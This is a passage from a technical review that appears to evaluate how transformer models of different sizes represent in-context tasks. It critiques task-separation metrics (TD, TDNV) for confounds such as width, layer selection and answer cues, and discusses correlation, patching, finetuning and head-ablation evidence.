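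*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the share of the variance in the hidden states that neither the task nor the current token explains. This ratio runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't grow with the number of tasks. It fell as the context grew longer and was smaller in later layers, where TDNV rises. The two measures may differ because the ratio removes the effect of the current token, while TDNV leaves in the effect of the query. Researchers who use the final arrow could adapt the method by measuring variance among prompts that share both task and query.

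The fall and rise of TDNV across layers results from training. Jiang and colleagues found that in Amber, a 6.7B model with published checkpoints, TDNV was flat across layers before training and the dip developed during training. When models of different sizes are compared, an effect of training could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

The number of demonstrations also has a strong effect. As it increased, TDNV fell at every layer, and Jiang and colleagues explain this by splitting a task vector into three parts:

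h(K) = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [h(K) − μ(K)]

Here h(K) is the vector from one prompt with K demonstrations, μ(K) is the average over such prompts, and μ(∞) is the limit of that average as K grows. The first bracket, the bias, is the difference between μ(K) and μ(∞). The second is the deviation of one prompt's vector from μ(K). In the paper's measurements, the bias and the variance of h(K) both shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K.

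They also prove a version of this for a single simplified attention layer. Its output at the query is an average of K + 1 terms, one from each demonstration and one from the query. If the terms are independent, the variance is proportional to 1/(K + 1), and the mean is

μ(K) = μ(0) / (K + 1) + K · μ(∞) / (K + 1)

The mean without demonstrations, μ(0), has a fifth of the weight with four demonstrations and a sixteenth with 15. If two tasks have the same queries, and therefore the same μ(0), their TDNV ratio is proportional to (K + 1)/K² under these formulas. That expression falls from 0.31 with four demonstrations to 0.07 with 15, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of more than four without any change in the model. TDNV values from studies with different numbers of demonstrations are therefore not comparable.

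When Jiang and colleagues added new demonstrations to the prompt, TDNV fell and accuracy rose. Repeating the existing demonstrations left both about the same, so a longer prompt does not lower TDNV by itself. Errors in later demonstrations raised TDNV more than errors in earlier ones. Every model in a size comparison should therefore get the same demonstrations in the same order.

### Pythia from 14M to 410M

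Jiang and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They calculated TDNV at every layer and measured accuracy with demonstrations, with a task vector from the best layer in place of the demonstrations, and with neither. Larger models tended to have lower TDNV in the middle layers, and they were more accurate both with demonstrations and with the task vector. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no table of values.

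This is direct evidence that larger models represent tasks more distinctly, in a family of models all trained on the same text. It supports the first explanation of higher few-shot accuracy, that larger models encode tasks better. The improvement with task vectors is harder to interpret, because a model also has to execute the task to answer correctly.

However, the Pythia experiment only tested models with up to 410 million parameters. The largest Pythia model is about 29 times that size, and Llama 3.1 405B is about a thousand times that size. Very small models may have great difficulty inferring even simple tasks, so separation could improve quickly at first and then level off. *From Compression to Expression* states in general terms that the pattern improves with model size, but the experiment can't show that this continues in models of the sizes people use today.

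Depth and width also change together in this range, so any of the differences in TDNV could come from having more layers to build the representation. Comparing Pythia models of equal depth (410M with 1.4B, and 2.8B with 6.9B) would help separate the two effects, but the largest model in the experiment is 410M.

Better separation may also not be enough to improve answers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, find that two geometric properties govern performance on classification tasks. One is how separable the queries' hidden states are, which emerges in early layers. The other is alignment, roughly how well the states point in the directions that produce the right labels, which develops in later layers. TD and TDNV don't measure alignment. Rotating all the hidden states in a layer together would not change the distances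 between them or either score, but the later layers could no longer use the states properly.

### Wider hidden states

Larger models usually have longer hidden states, and the additional dimensions may contain variation unrelated to the task. For example, if two tasks each have a variance of 3 and the squared distance between their means is 6, the ratio of variance to squared distance is 0.5. Adding 100 dimensions of pure noise, each with a variance of 0.03, raises the variance of each task to 6 but barely moves the means, so the ratio rises to about 1.0. The tasks then seem half as distinct, although the original dimensions still contain all the information about them.

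TD would hardly change in this example. Before the noise, the squared distance between two hidden states averages 6 if they belong to the same task and 12 if they don't. The noise raises these averages to 12 and 18, but the gap is still 6, and the amount it adds varies by only about 0.85 from one pair to another, so the nearest neighbours mostly stay the same.

A TDNV of 1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing at every width. The project page for *From Compression to Expansion* describes it as the point beyond which accuracy drops sharply, based on experiments that replaced some demonstrations with wrong ones. But suppose two tasks each have a variance of 6, spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, and the squared distance between their means is also 6. Only a thousandth of the variance lies along the line between the means, so the standard deviation in that direction is about 0.08, while the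 means are 2.4 apart. The groups don't overlap in that direction, even though TDNV is 1.

This type of noise raises TDNV in wider models, so it can't explain why the larger Pythia models have lower TDNV. It may have made the real improvement look smaller. In other model families, it could make separation seem to stop improving with size when it hasn't.

Researchers can check for this by reducing every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions, often with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most. In the example above, this would remove most of the noise, because no single noise dimension contributes much variance. The directions should come from a separate set of prompts. The comparison is also worth repeating with, say, 10, 50 and 200 dimensions, since the largest variation may come from the queries rather than the tasks.

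Another useful baseline is a version of each model with random weights. If the larger model already has a lower TDNV before training, that part of the difference comes from the architecture rather than training.

Shuffling the task labels among the hidden states shows what each score would be without any separation. TD should fall to about 0.14 with seven equally common classes. For TDNV, two random groups of 100 hidden states have slightly different means by chance, with a squared distance of about 2% of the variance. The ratio for each pair is then about 50, but it would be about 10 with 20 prompts per task. Because TDNV for poorly separated tasks depends on the number of prompts, that number should be the same for every model.

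### More layers to choose from

Reporting each model's best layer gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Llama 3.1 8B has an average TD of 0.68 for parts of speech. At that value, the standard error on one task with 100 hidden states is roughly √(0.68 × 0.32 / 100) = 0.047. The table shows how far the best layer's score would exceed the true TD on average if all of a model's layers had the same true TD and their errors were independent.

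| Model | Layers | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 0.06 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 0.11 |

If there were no real difference between the models, the 80-layer model would still score about 0.02 higher than the 26-layer model. The actual effect is probably smaller. Neighbouring layers have similar errors because every layer processes the same prompts and only adds to the hidden state it receives. TD also peaks in the middle, so fewer layers are likely to have the highest score. Averaging over seven classes would reduce the advantage further, to less than 0.01. This advantage matters most for claims about single tasks or small differences.

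The same problem affects each model's lowest TDNV, which Jiang and colleagues compare with accuracy in their size experiment. They also recommend using the lowest TDNV to find the best layer for a task vector, which is faster than testing an insertion at every layer. Researchers comparing sizes should confirm that the layer with the lowest TDNV is also the best layer for insertion in each model, since a mismatch at one size could look like a weaker task vector.

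Researchers can remove the advantage by choosing the layer with one set of prompts and calculating the score with another. For example, they could use 50 prompts per task to find the best layer and 50 new ones to measure TD there. Han and colleagues don't describe such a split. Reusing the same prompts would matter little when comparing tasks within one model, because the tasks all use the same layer, but it would matter more when comparing a 26-layer model with an 80-layer one.

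Held-out prompts remove the effect of chance, but a deeper model may still have a better layer because its layers divide the computation into smaller steps. To check this, a researcher could compare all 6 layers of Pythia 70M with every fourth layer of Pythia 410M. Plots should show relative depth, as in Skean (2025), which compares Pythia 410M with two other types of model. Middle layers in that study also scored higher on average than final layers across 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, which is another reason not to compare models at the last layer by default.

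### Tasks that are too easy to tell apart

TD can't exceed 1, so a larger model can't improve on tasks that a smaller one already separates perfectly. Suppose a small model separates eight of ten tasks perfectly but gets only half the hidden states right for the other two. Its average TD is 0.90. If a larger model reaches 0.9 on the two difficult tasks, its average is 0.98, which is only 0.08 higher even though its TD on those two tasks is 0.4 higher. On the eight easy tasks alone, both models would score 1.

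Han and colleagues acknowledge that TD is only meaningful for similar tasks that a model might confuse, so they gave the tasks in each set similar inputs. They also calculated TD for pairs of tasks to find which ones cluster together. Researchers planning a size comparison can use pairwise scores on the smallest model to select tasks that it separates better than chance but not perfectly. They should then use fresh prompts for the main comparison, because tasks selected for low scores in one model tend to score higher when measured again.

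Tasks with similar inputs can still be distinguished by simple differences in their answers. In the bitwise tasks, if each input digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a quarter of the answer digits are 1 for AND and NOR, three quarters for OR and NAND, and half for XOR, XNOR and Null. A model could partly separate the tasks by representing how common the digit 1 is, without identifying the operator. Guessing the task from the number of 1s in the 20 answer digits of four demonstrations would be right about 36% of the time, compared with 14% by chance and the measured TD of 43%.

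The overlap of XOR and XNOR with Null fits this pattern, since all three have the same share of 1s. This doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 8B relies on that share. AND and OR may also be easier because they are more common in ordinary text, as Han and colleagues suggest. A clearer test would compare tasks with the same share of 1s, such as AND and NOR. The letter tasks have a similar weakness, because only the upper-case task has capital letters in its answers. Next letter and previous letter are a better pair for comparing model sizes.

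Naming the task in the prompt can be an even stronger cue. When Han and colleagues did this, TD in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.68 to 0.97 for parts of speech and from 0.43 to 0.90 for bitwise operators. They interpret the result cautiously because TD for the operators was high even in the first layers, where the model has had little chance to infer anything from the demonstrations. The hidden states may only reflect the different words in the prompts.

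Shuffling the answers in prompts, as Todd and colleagues did to find function-vector heads, can help measure such cues because it keeps the same words or digits. If TD remains at 0.36 for the bitwise operators after shuffling, the share of 1s may explain most of the original score. In a similar test, Jiang and colleagues made every demonstration wrong, and the fall and rise of TDNV disappeared. This suggests their result depends on correct pairs, although the wrong answers may also have removed differences in vocabulary between the tasks. A size comparison should include the shuffled prompts for every model, because a larger model may also be better at picking up the cues. If TD rises with size as much on the shuffled prompts as on the correct ones, the increase isn't evidence that larger models represent the mapping from inputs to answers more distinctly.

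## Testing whether distinct representations predict accuracy

Researchers who have a separation score and a few-shot accuracy for each task usually start by checking whether the two rise together. A positive correlation does not by itself show that better task representations make larger models more accurate, because the claim that separation predicts accuracy can refer to three different comparisons, and only one of them involves model size.

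| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same | Another reason why TD and accuracy might rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across tasks | The task | The model | Some tasks are more common in the training text or easier to guess |
| Across checkpoints | The amount of training | The tasks and the model's size | Most abilities improve during training |
| Across sizes | The number of parameters | The tasks and, ideally, the training | Larger models may also execute tasks better |

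### A perfect correlation that leaves the size gap unexplained

The following invented example shows how a score can predict accuracy perfectly across tasks but not across model sizes. A small and a large model each do three tasks, and the large model is 20 percentage points more accurate on each. The last two columns give two possible sets of TD values for the large model.

| Task | Small model's TD | Small model's accuracy | Large model's accuracy | Large model's TD, case A | Large model's TD, case B |
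|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 60% | 80% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In case A, TD perfectly predicts which tasks each model does well on, since accuracy rises 20 points with every 0.2 rise in TD. But the two models have the same TD on every task, so TD explains none of the accuracy gap between them. In case B, all six points lie on one line, and the difference in TD accounts for the whole gap.

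The correlation within each model is 1 in both cases, so a study that reports only those correlations can't distinguish them. Pooling the two models doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation over all six points is still 0.85 in case A. A researcher has to split the gap between the models' average accuracies:

gap = b · (TD_large − TD_small) + remainder

Here b is the slope of the line within each model, in points of accuracy per unit of TD, and the TD values are averages over tasks. With b = 100, the 20-point gap is 100 × 0 + 20 in case A and 100 × 0.2 + 0 in case B. The remainder includes everything TD misses, such as better execution. Measurement error in TD flattens the fitted line, which shifts part of the effect of encoding into the remainder. If the slope partly reflects how common each task is in the training text, part of the remainder would instead be counted as an effect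 of encoding.

### Twelve tasks in five models

Han and colleagues compared TD with accuracy on their six part-of-speech tasks and six bitwise tasks, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

In all five models, tasks with higher TD tended to have higher accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the four tasks that overlapped with the random-answer Null class (adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR) generally had low accuracy and gained less from additional demonstrations. The link between TD and accuracy was clearest for nouns, pronouns, verbs, AND, NAND, OR and NOR in all five models. Han and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may have learned similar mechanisms for these tasks.

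With only six tasks in each set, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Finding the same trend in five models makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is weaker evidence than five independent experiments, because anything that makes AND easy for one model probably makes it easy for the others.

On four of the bitwise tasks, a model that had learned only how common the digit 1 is could also have higher TD and higher accuracy without computing any operator. With random inputs, three quarters of the digits in the answers to AND problems are 0, so a model that always answers 00000 would be right with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%. The same answer would do equally well on NOR, and 11111 would do equally well on OR and NAND. On XOR and XNOR, any fixed answer is right only 3% of the time. The share of 1s also distinguishes the four easier operators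 from the Null class, as the previous section explained, so learning it could raise TD too.

The best fixed answers would score an average of 17% over the six operators, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.2%. So fixed answers can't explain all of the model's accuracy, but they could explain much of the difference between the easy and the hard operators. Correcting each task's accuracy for its chance level would show how much of the correlation remains.

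A single line through all twelve tasks would be hard to interpret, because TD depends on which other tasks are in the set, and the two kinds of task may also differ in how hard they are to execute. In Llama 3.1 8B, average TD is 0.68 for parts of speech and 0.43 for bitwise operators, yet average accuracy is almost the same, at 25.5% and 26.2%.

To compare model sizes, Han and colleagues plot TD against accuracy in each model with lines of best fit, but they give no correlation coefficients. They don't claim that TD rises with model size. A positive slope in every model is consistent with both case A and case B.

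The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B limit how much of a gain in accuracy TD could explain. Across the part-of-speech tasks, the spread is 0.11 for TD and 6.7 points for accuracy. If these are standard deviations, the line of best fit can't be steeper than 6.7 / 0.11, or about 61 points per unit of TD. The line would then predict a gain of at most 20 points from raising TD from 0.68 to its maximum of 1. If a larger model gained 30 points on these tasks, the line from the 8B model would leave at least 10 of them unexplained.

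A stricter test would check whether the tasks whose TD rises most from the small model to the large one also gain the most accuracy. This removes any advantage that a task has equally at both sizes, such as a high score from always giving the same answer. With 100 hidden states per task, however, the change in one task's TD has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so changes below about 0.13 could be due to chance.

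### Checkpoints of one model

Han and colleagues used OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, to test whether TD tracks improvement during training. They measured TD and accuracy with four demonstrations at checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 500,000. Both rose gradually, and their gains closely matched.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model improves at many things during training and its TD would probably also correlate with abilities unrelated to demonstrations. The result still matters for comparing model sizes. Like TDNV in Amber, TD improved while the number of parameters stayed the same, so training alone can make tasks more distinct.

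A smaller experiment by Han and colleagues gives better evidence because they could follow each task separately. They trained a 12-layer transformer on four regression tasks. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and each task used a different four of them to calculate its output. A model that has inferred which four numbers matter can in principle solve the task from about four examples, while one that hasn't may need up to 16.

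The error on one task dropped abruptly at around epoch 10 of training, when its hidden states separated from those of the other tasks. The hidden states of the other three tasks stayed together for longer, and the errors on those tasks fell in two smaller steps, at around epochs 10 and 40. By the end, all four tasks had separate hidden states and the model was close to the best possible error. The task that separated first also improved first, which general training progress alone would not explain. In one of three repetitions, however, all four tasks improved together.

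High accuracy may not always require separate representations. Han and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of regression types, including linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression (which bends the line at zero). In the main text, they report that the model did well on these three tasks even though the hidden states for the tasks overlapped, and suggest that one procedure could solve all three. In the appendix, however, they describe the figure showing these hidden states as evidence of clear separation. If the main text is correct, a low TD does not reduce accuracy when confusing two tasks leads to the same answer.

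### Dividing a gain between encoding and execution

A simple model of few-shot accuracy multiplies two rates:

accuracy = encoding rate × execution rate

The encoding rate is the share of prompts on which the model identifies the right task, and the execution rate is the share of those prompts that it answers correctly. The formula assumes that the model always answers wrongly when it misidentifies the task. Suppose the encoding rate rises from 0.6 in a small model to 0.9 in a large one, and the execution rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

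| | Execution rate 0.5 | Execution rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding rate 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Encoding rate 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.72, a gain of 0.42. Better encoding alone would add 0.15 and better execution alone 0.18, and the remaining 0.09 appears only when both improve. The number of points due to encoding therefore depends on execution. It is 0.15 if execution stays at the lower rate and 0.24 if execution has already improved. Ratios avoid this problem. Encoding improves by a factor of 1.5 and execution by a factor of 1.6, which together raise accuracy by a factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, encoding accounts for 46% of the gain and execution for 54%.

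Researchers can't use TD as the encoding rate because it depends on which other tasks are in the set. Adding a seventh operator similar to AND would lower TD for AND without changing how the model handles an AND prompt. Dividing accuracy by TD would also give Llama 3.1 8B an execution rate of 0.38 on parts of speech and 0.61 on bitwise operators, a difference that may reflect the choice of tasks in each set more than the model's skill. Researchers can roughly estimate the execution rate by measuring accuracy when the prompt names the task. If a model scores 0.30 with demonstrations alone and 0.50 when it also has the task's name, its estimated encoding rate is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6.

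A clear task representation may not be enough for high accuracy. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) trained a component to use hidden-state representations of tasks such as turning a present-tense verb into its gerund. Accuracy fell to 6% or less when the component received the representation of the wrong task, so it was using the representation to identify the task. But a component trained on three tasks scored about zero on a fourth. The representation could therefore indicate which task to do without containing the procedure for doing it.

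The same experiment found no clear difference between representations of rank 2, 8 and 32, where rank measures how much detail a representation can hold. A coarse representation was enough to tell these tasks apart. Once a model can tell them apart, a larger model could represent them more distinctly without being more accurate. The procedure may also have to adapt to the query. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed task vectors fail on complex tasks because the output depends on detailed interactions with the input.

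For classification tasks, researchers can also measure alignment, the second property that Yang and colleagues linked to accuracy and the one closer to execution. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated their measurements on three datasets, covering film reviews, news topics and question types, and again found that separability peaked well before alignment sharpened. If two models had equal separability but the larger one had better alignment, better execution would be the likelier explanation for its higher accuracy. Neither study establishes that alignment improves with size.

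### Correlations that pool tasks, prompts and models

Some of the highest published correlations between geometry and few-shot accuracy combine several comparisons. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers created tasks from the models' own hidden states. For each task, they chose a direction in the hidden states of one layer and labeled each sentence 1 or 0, depending on which side of zero it fell along that direction. The model then saw labeled sentences and had to predict the label of the next one. The directions ranged from those that captured a large share of the variation among sentences to the 512th largest, which captured very little. Because most of these labels didn't match a familiar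 category such as "moral" or "immoral", the model had to infer the rule from the examples.

Accuracy was higher on tasks based on directions with a lot of variation. On those tasks, the final-layer hidden states for the two labels also became easier to separate as the number of examples grew towards 500. The table gives the correlations between accuracy and four measures of this separation.

| Final-layer measure | Eight models, one dataset | Qwen3 4B, five datasets |
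|---|---|---|
| Capacity (how easily a flat boundary separates the labels) | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Radius (spread within each label) | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension (number of directions in that spread) | −0.87 | −0.58 |

The first column pools directions, layers, numbers of examples and models, so part of each correlation arises because a model usually does better with 400 examples than with 10. Case A showed that a pooled correlation can be 0.85 even when the score explains none of the gap between two models. The second column holds the model constant, and its correlations are weaker, although the change of datasets could also have lowered them.

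Xiong and colleagues measured how well the two possible answers separate within one task, whereas TD compares different tasks. In the final layer, where the model is about to answer, that separation reflects execution as well as encoding. Each model's labels were also based on its own hidden states, so models of different sizes did different tasks. The 512th direction isn't equivalent in models of different widths either, because a wider model has more directions in total. The study gives good evidence that geometry and accuracy are related, but it can't show whether geometry explains any advantage of larger models.

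How well distinct representations predict accuracy depends on the measure and the task. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning prompts. The classifiers were right every time at layer 32, about 80% of the way through the model. But differences in prompt format explained all of this separation, and the model's reasoning didn't vary between the three types. Representations can therefore be perfectly separable without predicting any difference in behaviour.

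*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states in Gemma 2 consistently followed a straighter path as the context grew in ordinary text and structured grid tasks, but not in few-shot and question-answering tasks. A geometric measure that works well on continuous text may therefore be a poor choice for studying few-shot demonstrations.

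### Eleven base models from 0.5B to 72B

Zeng and Wang (2026) come closer to comparing model sizes directly in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They tested seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 base models with 1 to 70 billion.

In their task, the model sees nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" and has to answer "left" or "right" to each. The prompt contains the history of earlier words, correct responses and rewards. Occasionally, the correct response to every word reverses without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one error can immediately give the new response to the other words, while a model that learns each word separately has to see them all again. The current set of correct responses corresponds roughly to the task in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

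Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions per model. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the error. The share of such sessions rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.83, P = 0.002).

They then measured how the hidden states represent the active rule set before and after the current word appears. Decoding accuracy is the success rate of a linear classifier that identifies the rule set. Generalization is the classifier's success rate on combinations of response and reward not included in its training data. Parallelism measures whether the hidden states change in the same direction from one rule set to the other for every combination. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with model size.

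| Measure | Before the word | After the word |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.35 (P = 0.30) | Positive and significant |
| Generalization | 0.35 (P = 0.30) | 0.49 (P = 0.12) |
| Parallelism | 0.66 (P = 0.03) | 0.40 (P = 0.23) |

All six trends are positive, which supports the idea that larger models represent the rule set more distinctly. But four could easily be due to chance, and the trend in parallelism before the word would not pass the stricter threshold of about 0.008 after correcting for six tests. Decoding accuracy after the word is also the measure that benefits most from high-dimensional hidden states. Zeng and Wang joined the hidden states of nearly all layers into one vector, which is much longer in a larger model, though they could reduce it to its main directions before training the classifier.

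The trend in behaviour is clearly stronger than most of the trends in geometry. If size affected behaviour only through generalization, and did so linearly, size could correlate no more strongly with behaviour than with generalization. The measured rank correlation with size is 0.89 for behaviour and 0.49 for generalization. With 11 models, however, the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.85, so these results don't rule out that size affects behaviour mostly through geometry.

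Zeng and Wang classed sessions by whether the model did significantly better than chance, which may also have made behaviour rise more steeply. In a session with 12 test trials, for example, the model needs at least 10 correct answers to pass. It would pass about 8% of such sessions if its true accuracy were 60%, 25% if it were 70%, and 56% if it were 80%. Equal steps in accuracy therefore become growing steps in the share of sessions passed, much as they do with exact match. Average accuracy on the test trials would be a better measure to compare with the geometry.

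Zeng and Wang also compared sessions with and without inference. After the word appeared, decoding accuracy for the rule set was 0.86 in sessions with inference and 0.73 in those without, and generalization and parallelism were also higher with inference. These averages combine all the models, and larger models contribute more of the sessions with inference, so model size may explain part of the difference. For example, suppose decoding accuracy is always 0.70 in a small model and 0.90 in a large one, and that 10% of the small model's sessions and 50% of the large model's show inference. With equal numbers of sessions, the averages would be 0.87 with inference and 0.77 without, even though decoding accuracy is unrelated to inference within each model. The significance test doesn't remove this effect because it shuffled the labels across all sessions, whereas shuffling them within each model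 would remove it.

Comparing trials within the same sessions avoids mixing model sizes. In sessions with inference, the geometry of the rule set was weaker on trials that the model got wrong, especially in parallelism. This suggests that representation and accuracy are linked within a model, but the first trial after each reversal complicates this interpretation. The model almost always gets that trial wrong because nothing has yet indicated that the rule set has changed. If the analysis includes those trials, the geometry will look weaker on errors no matter how well the model represents the rules it has been able to infer.

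## Testing by intervention whether the representation matters

Task separation and accuracy can rise together without either affecting the other, for example because both are higher on tasks that are common in the training text. To test whether a model uses its task representation, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change. They do this mainly by patching hidden states, ablating attention heads or finetuning selected layers.

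### What each intervention can show

Patching can show that a representation is enough to change an answer. Suppose a small model reads the fruit prompt and answers "citrus". A researcher replaces the hidden state at the final arrow with the model's average state for the colour task, and the answer becomes "yellow". Evidently, the model could already name the colour of a lemon and lacked only a clear representation of the task. If the answer stays wrong, the result is harder to interpret, because the inserted state may not contain the task in a usable form, or the later layers may be unable to carry it out.

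Ablation can show that a model needs a component. If disabling eight heads lowers accuracy much more than disabling eight random ones, the model was relying on them. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have been using the heads, since other heads can sometimes supply the same information. Setting a head's output to zero can give the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, which can itself lower accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt instead replace the output with its average over many prompts. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment that uses zeros but compares the result with disabling the same number of random heads in each layer, so a difference can't arise just because some layers matter more than others.

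Finetuning means training a model further. Researchers can restrict it to some layers to test whether improving one part of the model raises accuracy. Finetuning is the least precise of these methods because training changes whatever lowers the loss, which may include much more than the task representation.

### Patching the right task and the wrong one

Han and colleagues first tried patching on the small transformer they had trained on four regression tasks. They replaced its hidden states in layer 5 with the average state for one of the tasks and measured the error. Partway through training, the states for one task had separated while those for the other three still overlapped. Swapping states among those three barely changed the error, but swapping between the separate task and the other three raised it sharply. By the end of training, when all four tasks had separate states, inserting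 the average state for the right task lowered the error and inserting any other raised it. The model seems to have learned one procedure for each cluster of hidden states.

Removing attention heads one at a time supported this, since the four tasks depended on different heads. But the model trained on several types of regression relied on many of the same heads for linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression, which fits the suggestion that one procedure could solve all three.

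They then patched Llama 3.1 8B at the layer with the highest TD for each set of tasks, inserting the average state for either the correct task or the Null class, whose answers are random.

| Inserted state | Well-separated tasks (such as nouns, verbs, AND, OR) | Overlapping tasks (adjectives, prepositions, XOR, XNOR) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct task | Accuracy up by as much as about 14% | Up by only about 2% |
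| Null | Down by as much as about 15% | Down by about 6% |

The hidden states at these layers therefore affect the answers, which a correlation could not show. Han and colleagues also conclude that task vectors work better when the tasks are well separated. This is plausible, but the two columns could differ for other reasons. The average state for XOR may contain little about XOR, or it may contain enough but the later layers can't compute the operator. The smaller losses in the last row could also be a floor effect, because a task with an accuracy of 6% can't lose more than 6 points.

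The published patching results cover only one pretrained model, so they don't show whether better encoding explains why larger models do better. Researchers could test this by patching each model with its own average state for the correct task. In the invented example from the previous section, the small model identifies the task on 60% of prompts and then answers correctly half the time, while the large model's rates are 90% and 80%. With a perfect patch, both models would identify the task on every prompt. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 50% in the small model and from 72% to 80% in the large one, so the gap would shrink from 42 to 30 percentage points, and the remaining gap would come from execution.

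### Finetuning early or late layers

If the early layers encode the task and the later ones execute it, training the early layers should improve TD and accuracy together. Han and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, by finetuning either the first ten or the last ten. They used 10,000 examples, with a separate model for each set of tasks, and trained with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. They also tested the original model with the task named in the prompt. The accuracies below are for prompts with four demonstrations.

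| Condition | TD, parts of speech | Accuracy, parts of speech | TD, bitwise | Accuracy, bitwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers finetuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers finetuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues take these results as evidence that better encoding raises accuracy. Finetuning the first ten layers improved both scores and beat finetuning the last ten by about 36 points on parts of speech and 24 on bitwise operators. Accuracy was nearly perfect on every operator except XNOR, whose hidden states still overlapped with those of the Null class. The average and spread they report would fit an accuracy of about 97% on the other five operators and a little under 60% on XNOR.

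But the same table shows that accuracy can rise a great deal while TD stays the same. Finetuning the last ten layers raised bitwise accuracy by 40 points. TD could not have changed, because it comes from layer 13 and the finetuning only affected layers 23 to 32. On parts of speech, finetuning the last ten layers gave almost the same accuracy as naming the task, although TD was 0.68 with finetuning and 0.97 with naming. Finetuning the first ten layers gave almost the same TD as naming the task, but its accuracy was 69%, compared with 34% for naming.

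The last ten layers may have become better at computing the operators, which would be an improvement in execution. They may also have learned to infer the operator from the demonstrations, since their attention heads can read from those positions too. Measuring TD in layers 23 to 32 before and after finetuning would help distinguish these possibilities.

What the first ten layers learned is also uncertain. Finetuning them changes the input to all 22 later layers, so it could also help with execution, for instance by making the representation of the query's digits clearer. The slope across tasks gives a rough check. On parts of speech, it was at most about 61 points of accuracy per unit of TD, so the increase from 0.68 to 0.95 would predict a gain of at most about 16 points, but the actual gain was 44. Either the slope greatly understates the effect of encoding, or much of the gain came from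 something else.

Finetuning on 10,000 examples also makes the tasks familiar. A model then only has to identify which of six operators the demonstrations illustrate, which is probably easier than inferring a task it has rarely seen.

Han and colleagues caution that the high TD values for prompts that name the task may only reflect their different wording. The accuracies are still informative, because the instruction removes most of the doubt about which task is meant. Even then, the model got about two thirds of the part-of-speech queries wrong. If accuracy with the task named is taken as the execution rate, as in the previous section, the encoding rate is 0.74 and the execution rate is 0.34 on parts of speech, compared with 0.46 and 0.57 on bitwise operators. On these estimates, better encoding could more than double this model's accuracy on bitwise operators but would raise it by only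 about a third on parts of speech.

### Removing heads from twelve models

Of the intervention studies, Yin and Steinhardt's provides the most evidence about model size. They removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether few-shot accuracy depends more on induction heads, which can copy from earlier in the prompt, or on function-vector heads, which help represent the task.

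They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, a model reads a random sequence of 50 tokens twice. The score is the share of a head's attention during the second reading that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled answers. They calculated this score on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks. But four of the 19 are variations on Todd and colleagues' tasks, so the separation isn't complete.

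In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that help represent the task. To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, but when they removed induction heads, they kept any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa.

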